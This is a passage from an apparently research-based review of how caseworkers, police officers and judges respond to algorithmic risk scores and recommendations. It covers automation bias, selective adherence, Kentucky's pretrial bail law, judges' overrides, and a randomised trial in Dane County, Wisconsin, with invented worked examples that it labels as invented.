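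Seven of the nine participants who combined still showed some bias in their decisions. Snow told participants about a boy whom the tool rated low risk apart from some poor school attendance, and said that a week earlier the agency had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said they would now be more cautious. Others said they would treat the boy as high risk because they already believed that poor attendance was a bad sign. Snow's standard for bias may be a little strict, since a recent missed case is some evidence that the tool underrates this kind of child. She accepts that she cannot rule this out, but several participants described their own reaction as worry.

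The one person who deferred had said earlier in the interview that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and found no cause to worry about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that caution explains this answer more than automation bias does. Closing a case against her own judgment because the score was low would be clearer evidence of automation bias, but nobody in the study did that.

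### Police officers and a mock escape-route tool

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) used an online survey experiment with 124 Dutch police officers to vary whether advice matched what the officers already thought. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

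The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would expect to be right. Robbers of cash machines, for example, nearly always leave by motorway in a fast car. The system recommended either the place that fitted this professional judgment or the other one, at random, and half of the versions added a short explanation. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages over 294 completed scenarios:

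| Recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

In the main analysis, advice that contradicted the officers' judgment lowered trust by 0.38 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no statistically significant difference (0.13 points, p = 0.33), but the sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect. The explanations were also only a sentence or two long, and the one for the cash machine was that robbers often flee by motorway, which officers already knew.

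Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI recommendations only when these confirm what they already thought. The averages support a weaker claim, because officers trusted contrary advice somewhat less but still rated it above the middle of the scale.

The link between trust and action is weaker still. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of choosing the recommended place, a result that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). A rough calculation, multiplying the two estimates, suggests that when advice matched an officer's judgment, the added trust raised the odds of following it by about 10 percent. None of the three hypotheses directly compares how often officers followed matching and contrary advice.

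Such a comparison would not have measured influence anyway, since an officer who would have gone to the motorway regardless also counts as following advice to go there. Measuring influence requires knowing where officers go without advice. The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown how many officers the system influenced, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

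### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selten and colleagues credit Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc with the first experimental test of automation bias among street-level decision-makers, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers after receiving a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the study found no automation bias in the sense of special deference to machines. People might still defer too much to advice of any kind, which a comparison between two advisers would not reveal.

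The second experiment repeated this null result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. But when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, selective adherence did not appear. They suggested that officials had become more alert to the danger after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination.

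A more recent experiment also suggests that results from the general public may not carry over to professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to automation bias and better at judging how far to trust AI. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, though the two groups presumably differ in many other ways. It also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so an agency that warns staff not to trust a tool blindly should not assume they will then use it well.

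### Agreement and reliance

Managers can easily count how often final decisions match a tool's recommendation, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff rely on the tool. Two offices with the same rate can differ greatly in how much the tool influences them. Office A below is the hotline from the first worked example, and Office B is another invented one.

| What happens to 1,000 reports (invented) | Office A | Office B |
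|---|---|---|
| Worker and tool agree from the start | 800 | 600 |
| Worker switches to the tool's answer | 40 | 240 |
| Worker keeps her own answer | 160 | 160 |
| Final decisions that match the tool | 840 | 840 |

The two offices differ only in their workers' first opinions. Workers override the tool equally often in both, but it changes 4 percent of decisions in Office A and 24 percent in Office B.

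Douglas County's procedure comes close to recording what staff thought before they saw the score, because the teams discussed each report first. But staff who know a score is coming may anticipate it, so their early opinions may not be fully independent. One team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse its decision to close a report. A more cautious team might have chosen to investigate from the start to avoid that dispute, and the transcript would then show no change of mind. Randomly withholding the score from some teams, as the county's trial did, can also detect this kind of influence.

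If staff followed a tool only when its advice matched their own views, it would change no decisions. They would reject all contrary advice, whether faulty or good. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can stop a biased system from misleading them, but that it will be hard to correct officers' own biases with a carefully corrected system. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because officers still placed some trust in contrary advice and two high scores did change decisions in Douglas County. Staff who reject advice because it surprises them are also not very good at detecting faults, since they will miss errors that fit their expectations.

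Selective adherence can also make a fair tool produce unfair results. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 of every 100 good teachers, whatever their background. If officials accept 8 of those 10 wrong predictions for minority teachers but 4 of 10 for other teachers, good minority teachers are wrongly judged twice as often. An audit of the tool alone would miss this disparity because the tool's error rates are equal. The auditor would also have to compare how often officials accepted the same advice for each group.

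Agreement between the score and the staff is also weaker confirmation than it seems. A model that predicts removal from home is trained on earlier decisions to remove children. If past caseworkers were too suspicious of a certain kind of family, the score and the current team may both reflect that bias. The Douglas County model was trained on neighbouring counties' records, so it was not just repeating local staff's decisions, but staff in those counties may well have shared some of the same assumptions. A high score and a worried team would then agree because of the same bias, and in the recorded meetings, discussion stopped once the score and the team agreed.

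## How recommendations change judges' decisions, and why the change is often small

The Douglas County teams received a score without a recommended decision, and some caseworkers found mid-range scores useless. Many American courts also give judges a recommendation, so judges don't have to work out what to do about a moderate risk. But courts usually introduce the score and the recommendation together, so researchers who compare decisions before and after can't tell which one judges responded to. For example, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used records from a large Texas county to study how a risk score policy affected bond decisions, pretrial detention and reoffending before trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that such studies compare a court without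 an algorithm to one with an algorithm, whether or not the algorithm comes with recommendations. She found a place that introduced recommendations after it had introduced scores.

### A recommendation added to a known score

In the spring of 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers were already scoring defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A pending case added 7 points, and most other risk factors added 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's booking into jail, an officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but didn't give the points.

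In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright calls such a release "lenient bail." The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

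Suppose a man has a pending case, an earlier failure to appear, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug use. These give him 13 points, so the judge hears that he is a moderate risk and that the law recommends lenient bail. If the officer can't verify that the man has enough money to live on, his score rises to 14. The judge now hears "high risk" and receives no recommendation, although the man's estimated risk has hardly changed.

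Albright compared defendants on either side of this cut-off, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Besides having a different recommendation, defendants with 14 points had a worse label, and about 60 percent had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40 percent of those just below the cut-off. Because both of these differences existed before the law, she measured how much more often judges gave lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it, both before and after the law.

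| Period | Extra lenient bail just below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 percentage points |
| After the law | 12.7 percentage points |
| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so an extra 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

Part of that increase might still come from the scores. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who had ignored the levels would have responded to them like other judges, this implies that judges had been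 using them in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

The effect of the recommendation is then 6.2 − 0.2*L* points, where *L* is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". From the gap before the law, Albright calculated that *L* could be between 0 and 8.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is her main result, a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions for cases close to the cut-off.

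The true range is probably wider, because this one accounts for uncertainty about *L* but not about the other estimates, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. A simpler comparison of all low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones also shows a large change. Lenient bail for the first group rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about half, although this figure isn't adjusted for judges who were new to the risk levels.

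### The personal cost of a mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made lenient mistakes cheaper for judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she needlessly sets bail that the defendant can't pay, the mistake stays hidden. In Albright's model a judge compares two expected costs to herself:

- **Money bail:** the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the cost to the judge of detaining him.
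- **Lenient bail:** the chance that he misses court or is arrested again, multiplied by the cost to the judge of having released him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge would receive 2 units of criticism if he were detained. Her expected criticism from setting money bail is then 1 unit. She estimates a 20 percent chance of misconduct, which would bring her 8 units, so her expected criticism from lenient bail is 1.6 units and she sets money bail. If the law recommends release, she can share the blame with the legislature. The criticism for a mistake might then fall to 4 units, and her expected criticism from lenient bail to 0.8, so she releases him even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

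If recommendations worked only by passing on predictions, the new law should not have changed judges' decisions, because judges already had the risk levels. The rise in lenient bail is evidence against this, but it could have other causes. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of defendants. Albright addressed this by excluding those offences.

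The recommendation may also have given judges new information. They heard the word "moderate" without a percentage, and a judge who had assumed it meant "fairly dangerous" could have learned from the law that the state considered the risk lower. Albright's prediction-only account doesn't allow for this. However, she also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. New information about risk can't easily explain why the use of lenient bail for these defendants still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, since judges could already see that they were low risk.

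This leaves several explanations that have nothing to do with risk, and the Kentucky data can't separate them. Judges may have wanted protection from blame, felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason on a short phone call. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with reduced liability.

The evidence for liability in particular comes from what people say and do in other places. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. They did so partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A judge interviewed by Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, admitted to sometimes citing the risk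 score and the statute to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

Recommendations have also changed decisions outside bail. Albright describes research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl on sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and errors in either direction affected the actual sentences. An arithmetic error contains no information about the offender, so this is good evidence that the recommendation itself influences the decision. David Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is less clear that removing the recommendations caused the fall.

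### A large effect on bail and a small one on release

Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for defendants with scores below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases. It raised the share of these cases in which judges gave lenient bail by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent. That was a large increase over their earlier practice, but judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. Albright calculates that the state would have matched what judges were already doing if it had recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail.

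The effect on the number of people in jail was smaller still. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. This is partly because many defendants had already been paying money bail, so lenient bail saved them money without changing whether they went home. If judges mostly dropped money bail for people who could have paid, a large change in bail would produce few extra releases.

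A 2018 study of bail, which Albright cites, gave researchers reason to hope for larger effects. In it, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm deciding alone could reduce jail populations by 42 percent with no change in crime. No court in these studies let an algorithm decide alone, so the estimate is a poor forecast of what happens when a judge receives advice and can easily reject it.

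The change in Kentucky also faded. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, was the first to study the 2011 law, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She measured the law's overall effect without isolating the effect of the recommendation. More than half of the overall effect had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Esthappan describes Stevenson's results as a sharp rise in judges' use of the tool, then an equally sharp decline as the bureaucracy's early support for it weakened. Albright's estimates cover only the first two years because her data end in June 2013.

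The decline is harder to interpret because Kentucky stopped using the 12-question checklist in mid-2013, so judges in 2016 no longer had the scores that Albright studied. If judges had followed the recommendation mainly to protect themselves from blame, its influence would plausibly have weakened as officials stopped promoting it and the public forgot the law. Judges may just as well have tried leniency, seen some defendants fail to appear and gone back to their old habits.

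An average can also hide many changes to individual sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies the introduction of risk scores in Virginia felony sentencing, where judges kept their discretion. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. If 100 people get two more months and another 100 get two fewer, the average sentence stays the same although the tool has affected 200 people.

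Age is a particular difficulty when judges use risk scores in sentencing. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because the young seem less to blame. Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's work as evidence that people may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a defendant's age. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than his score suggests may fully accept the prediction but think the sentence should depend on something else, such as how much he is to blame.

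### The same score and a different response

An earlier version of Albright's paper includes an analysis by race that she left out of the main text in 2025. Before the 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail about equally often. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants.

Albright estimates that the gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and more of them were over the cut-off. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges responded. The Intercept likewise reports a 2019 finding that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores.

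The racial difference arose mostly because some judges responded less to the recommendation than others, not because each judge followed it for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the figure is above 30 percent. Judges in the counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response was 4.1 points smaller. Stevenson had found much the same for pretrial release.

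Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, where the public may scrutinize leniency more closely. This explanation fits her theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The link between racial mix and judges' resistance remained about as large when she accounted for judges' experience, local crime or contested elections, but it was no longer statistically significant once she included whether a county was rural. The judges who resisted may have been responding to something else about larger towns.

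The result for a Black defendant in one of the state's more diverse counties is the same whatever causes the gap, but the way to close it depends on the cause. Training each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike would do little if most already do. The state would instead have to persuade judges in those counties to follow the recommendation as often as judges elsewhere.

### When judges use a score and when they ignore it

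Court records show that judges in Kentucky departed from recommendations but give little idea of why. Esthappan asked judges directly, interviewing 27 in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. He also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. A typical hearing lasted about five minutes.

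Lack of time made judges more willing to use the score. One said that if he had run into court without preparing, he would open the file and go straight to the number, but with more time he would look for the reasons behind a high score and decide whether he agreed. Another found scores useful only when they were very high or very low. Several doubted that the scores were accurate but used them because they had little else to go on.

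Judges also rejected scores that didn't fit their view of the charge. One described disregarding the high score of a 62-year-old who had a long criminal record but was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Months later Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. The tool didn't account for weapons, so she was using information it lacked. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examined whether overrides improve decisions and found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

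The third influence was fear of publicity. One judge described releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurt somebody as a "worst nightmare." Judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would appear in the paper tomorrow. In the court Esthappan observed, most hearings began with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When judges wanted to depart from a score, they said they were ruling "despite the" score and commented briefly on the case.

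Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but in his interviews they also used scores to justify leniency, as the judge who cited the score against a victim's wishes did. He notes that the study doesn't systematically measure how these practices affect release. The interviews do support his point that judges face unequal risks. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may face political backlash, while one who detains a low-risk defendant almost never will. A recommendation to release can offset some of the resulting pressure to detain, but a recommendation to detain adds to it.

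Local relationships also mattered. Judges in the southern county, most of whom hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did. Esthappan cites Angèle Christin's fieldwork in a southern courtroom, where judges went further and effectively ignored the scores, which they saw as a form of supervision that devalued their skills. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes similar resistance among Pennsylvania judges to a sentencing tool that predicts reoffending. Albright cites both as examples of a gap between how designers expect staff to use an algorithm and how staff use it.

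Judges elsewhere report agreeing with the tool more often. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. As with the two invented hotline offices, this agreement doesn't show how often the tool changed their minds.

### Recommendations before an election

Judges' fear of publicity should be greatest when they are about to face voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 colleagues who were not, using 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. The two groups handled very similar cases.

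| Recommendation | Share of hearings | Share of these defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 80% | 88% |
| Detain | 20% | 67% |

Over the whole period, the outcome differed from the recommendation in 23 percent of hearings. In more than half of these hearings, judges were more lenient than the tool and released people it had recommended detaining.

Just before the election, judges who faced voters became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This timing fits Albright's theory, because releasing someone against the tool's advice is most dangerous to a judge when an opponent can put it in an advertisement. The theory explains the timing much better than a change in judges' trust in the tool, since there is no obvious reason for that trust to rise for a few months and then fall. Alternatively, the judges may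 simply have become harsher towards defendants they already regarded as dangerous. These would mostly be the same people the tool recommended detaining, so judges might have acted similarly without it.

Angelova and colleagues found little change in pretrial misconduct and concluded that more public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The finding rules out a large gain in safety, but not a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the election judges released 57 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining, instead of 67 percent. These people appear in only a fifth of hearings, so the overall detention rate would rise by 2 percentage points. If 40 percent of the extra detainees would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, the misconduct rate across all hearings would fall by 0.8 points. With 17 judges and a few months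 of cases, a change that small could easily go undetected.

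## How to tell whether an override was right, and what judges' overrides show

The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell whether an override was right. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice can find out if the release went badly, but a judge who detains someone the tool would have released never learns whether detention was necessary. Court records therefore show mistakes only in lenient overrides.

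### Two judges with the same release rate

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges, so the two groups are alike. The tool recommends releasing 80 in each group. One judge always follows it. The other also releases 80, but she detains 10 whom the tool recommended releasing and releases 10 whom it recommended detaining. Misconduct here means missing court or getting arrested for a new crime before trial, and all the numbers are invented.

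| | Judge who follows the tool | Judge who overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Released on the tool's recommendation | 80 people, 14 with misconduct | 70 people, 10 with misconduct |
| Released against its recommendation | None | 10 people, 3 with misconduct |
| Everyone released | 80 people, 14 with misconduct | 80 people, 13 with misconduct |

Of the 10 people the second judge released against the tool's advice, 30 percent committed misconduct, compared with 14 percent of the others she released. Her overrides look reckless. But she released those 10 in place of 10 people she detained, so the useful comparison is with how the detained people would have behaved. Her own records can't show this, but her colleague's can. He released all 80 people the tool recommended, and 14 of them committed misconduct. Her 70 produced only 10 cases, so the 10 people she held back would probably have produced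 about 4. She swapped 4 failures for 3, a slight improvement on the tool. (With real groups this small, a difference of one could easily be luck.)

The comparison works only because both judges release the same number of people. If she had released only the 60 people the tool ranked safest, her misconduct rate would probably have been lower than her colleague's, but only because she was stricter. At equal release rates, a lasting difference in misconduct must come from whom each judge releases or what the judge does for them afterwards.

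Real records can be misread in the same way. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues studied a city where judges released some defendants whom the tool recommended detaining. Those defendants had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than defendants released on the tool's recommendation. The difference mainly shows that the tool could distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, and it leaves open whether the judges chose the right exceptions. The researchers also tested two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released and that all of them would have. Across these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranges from 0 to 98 percent.

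### Estimating how the tool would have done alone

Few judges follow the tool every time, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what results such a judge would have had. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain, which the tool made in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, including 54 percent of those to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

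The court ran day and night with judges working in rotation, so a defendant's judge depended largely on when the police arrested him. Among defendants who came in at similar times, the groups seen by different judges were alike in every characteristic the researchers could check. The rotation therefore assigned defendants to judges much as chance does in the invented example.

The estimate has three steps:

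1. Take all defendants with scores up to some cut-off. Judges released different shares of this group, so plot each judge's misconduct rate among those released against the share released. Then fit a straight line and extend it to 100 percent. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group.
2. Repeat this for other cut-offs. Releasing everyone below a given cut-off means releasing a certain share of all defendants, so the results trace out the tool's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent.
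3. Subtract the tool's misconduct rate from each judge's actual rate, at that judge's own release rate. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the tool.

For example, suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the people the tool recommends releasing and has a misconduct rate of 13.0 percent, while another releases 90 percent and has a rate of 13.4 percent. A line through these invented points reaches 13.8 percent at 100 percent release. The researchers' actual estimate for this group, based on all 62 judges, was also 13.8 percent.

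The method depends on the line being a fair guide beyond the data. It has to extend only a fairly short way, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, their main result hardly changed. They also had to assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, but not that all judges are equally good at predicting it, as some older methods effectively do.

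### Most judges did worse than the tool

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than it would have been under the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Their later abstract in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The reason is that 15.9 percent of the people judges released committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7 percent would have if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, the people judges jailed were less likely on average to commit misconduct than the people they released. This finding is weaker than the comparison with the tool, because the 69 percent has a standard error of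 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90 percent. The 14.7 percent also has a standard error of one point, which is nearly as large as the 1.2-point gap between it and 15.9 percent.

The random-release result implies that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but raise the total number who commit misconduct. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants were released and committed misconduct. If everyone were released, that number would rise to 14.7.

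The 90 percent figure describes the judges as a group. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy for the researchers to reliably identify the other 10 percent, but the differences between judges were not just luck. Among judges with enough cases, if one judge's early record predicted a misconduct rate 1 point higher than another's, relative to the tool's rate, that judge's rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points higher by the same measure.

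### What the better judges did differently

To look for reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. A judge counted as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90 percent. This is a generous standard, because a judge with an 80 percent chance of doing worse would qualify. The averages they report imply that the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases, so the findings cover more than the top 10 percent of judges. The group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

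High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, and at similar scores, so their success didn't come from deferring more. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor made no clear difference either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with a standard error of 12 points and several other traits tested, this could be due to chance.

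The high-skill and low-skill judges also used the tool's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs, then estimated the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the judges had followed the predictions. The rates were almost identical for the two groups. The high-skill judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information that the judges had and the tool did not.

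Much of this information was in the printed report the judges read, which gave the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had added. Judges had generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually took less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. Low-skill judges were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct.

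The low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the low-skill judges' rate down about 12 points by the second shift. Judges in Esthappan's interviews had described their fear of releasing someone who then hurt somebody, and a similar fear seems to have affected how these judges treated defendants who had nothing to do with the crime.

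The two groups also set different conditions. At the same score, low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. High-skill judges more often ordered pretrial supervision (by 13 points), drug or alcohol conditions (9 points) or no contact with a victim (7 points). In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

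These conditions make "skill" a little ambiguous. A judge who notices an addiction may predict misconduct better, but she may also prevent it by ordering treatment. Some of the high-skill judges' advantage could therefore come from helping the people they released rather than from choosing the right people to release, though that would still count in favour of discretion.

### Judges with other aims

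The most obvious objection is that a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk for a good reason. If she releases a mother whose children have no one else to look after them, and detains a man who poses slightly less risk but has no dependants, she will look like a poor predictor in the comparison even if she predicted both risks accurately.

The law in this city does not support her view. Bail judges could consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bore on misconduct, and the court told them so explicitly. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may pursue several aims at once in sentencing, which would make a comparison like theirs hard to interpret. But judges may not always obey such a restriction, and the researchers tested several other aims the bail judges might have had.

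Some judges might care much more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

Other judges might favour certain kinds of defendant. A judge who is lenient with the young will release riskier young people than old ones, which looks like bad prediction when all ages are compared together. If she is only favouring the young, her decisions should no longer look like bad prediction when young people are compared only with each other. The researchers compared judges with the tool separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

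Most judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. The researchers measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Only about a third of judges had a smaller gap than the tool, and judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer.

These tests can't rule out every merciful reason for an override. The mother with no childcare could belong to any of the groups, and the cost of misconduct doesn't include what happens to her children. But it's hard to see what legitimate aim a judge serves by detaining more people because of somebody else's crime. So some overrides seem to have been mistakes, even if others were deliberate and humane.

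### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who could all see the tool, while a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing such a tool made any difference. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county randomly chose half of its first court hearings to include a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky's call centres use. The official at each hearing either released the defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail. PBS Wisconsin, a public broadcaster, described one hearing at which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the public defender for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, ordering a signature bond.

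The trial still had a selective labels problem, because nobody could see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing how many people in each half of the trial received a signature bond and caused no trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings in each half, and the number is 600 without the tool and 610 with it. Because the halves were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. If 10 more of them received one with the tool, then 10 fewer received cash bail needlessly. This method measures the change in needless cash bail decisions, but not their total number.

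They applied this to 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives these figures for how often the decision matched the tool's recommendation, whether or not the judge saw it:

| Decision | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the tool's | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the tool's | 9.4% | 7.4% |

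The judge would usually have agreed with the tool anyway, and seeing its recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, meaning needless cash bail plus signature bonds that ended in misconduct. The best policy the researchers found was to show the judge the tool only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning of violence. This would have cut the share of wrong decisions by only about 1 percentage point.

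The researchers also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how one weighs needless bail against being too lenient. For new violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable if needless cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest for a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable only if needless cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date.

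This finding need not contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies compared the tool with judges in different ways. Angelova and colleagues gave the tool the same release rate as each judge. In Dane County the tool had its own, stricter cut-off and recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If that is roughly the true risk, requiring cash bail from 36 percent of defendants is unnecessary for at least 31 percent of all defendants, however well the tool ranks them. At the judge's rate of 25 percent, it is unnecessary for at least 20 percent. Much of the tool's poor result could therefore come from its cut-off, which the county could change without altering the scores.

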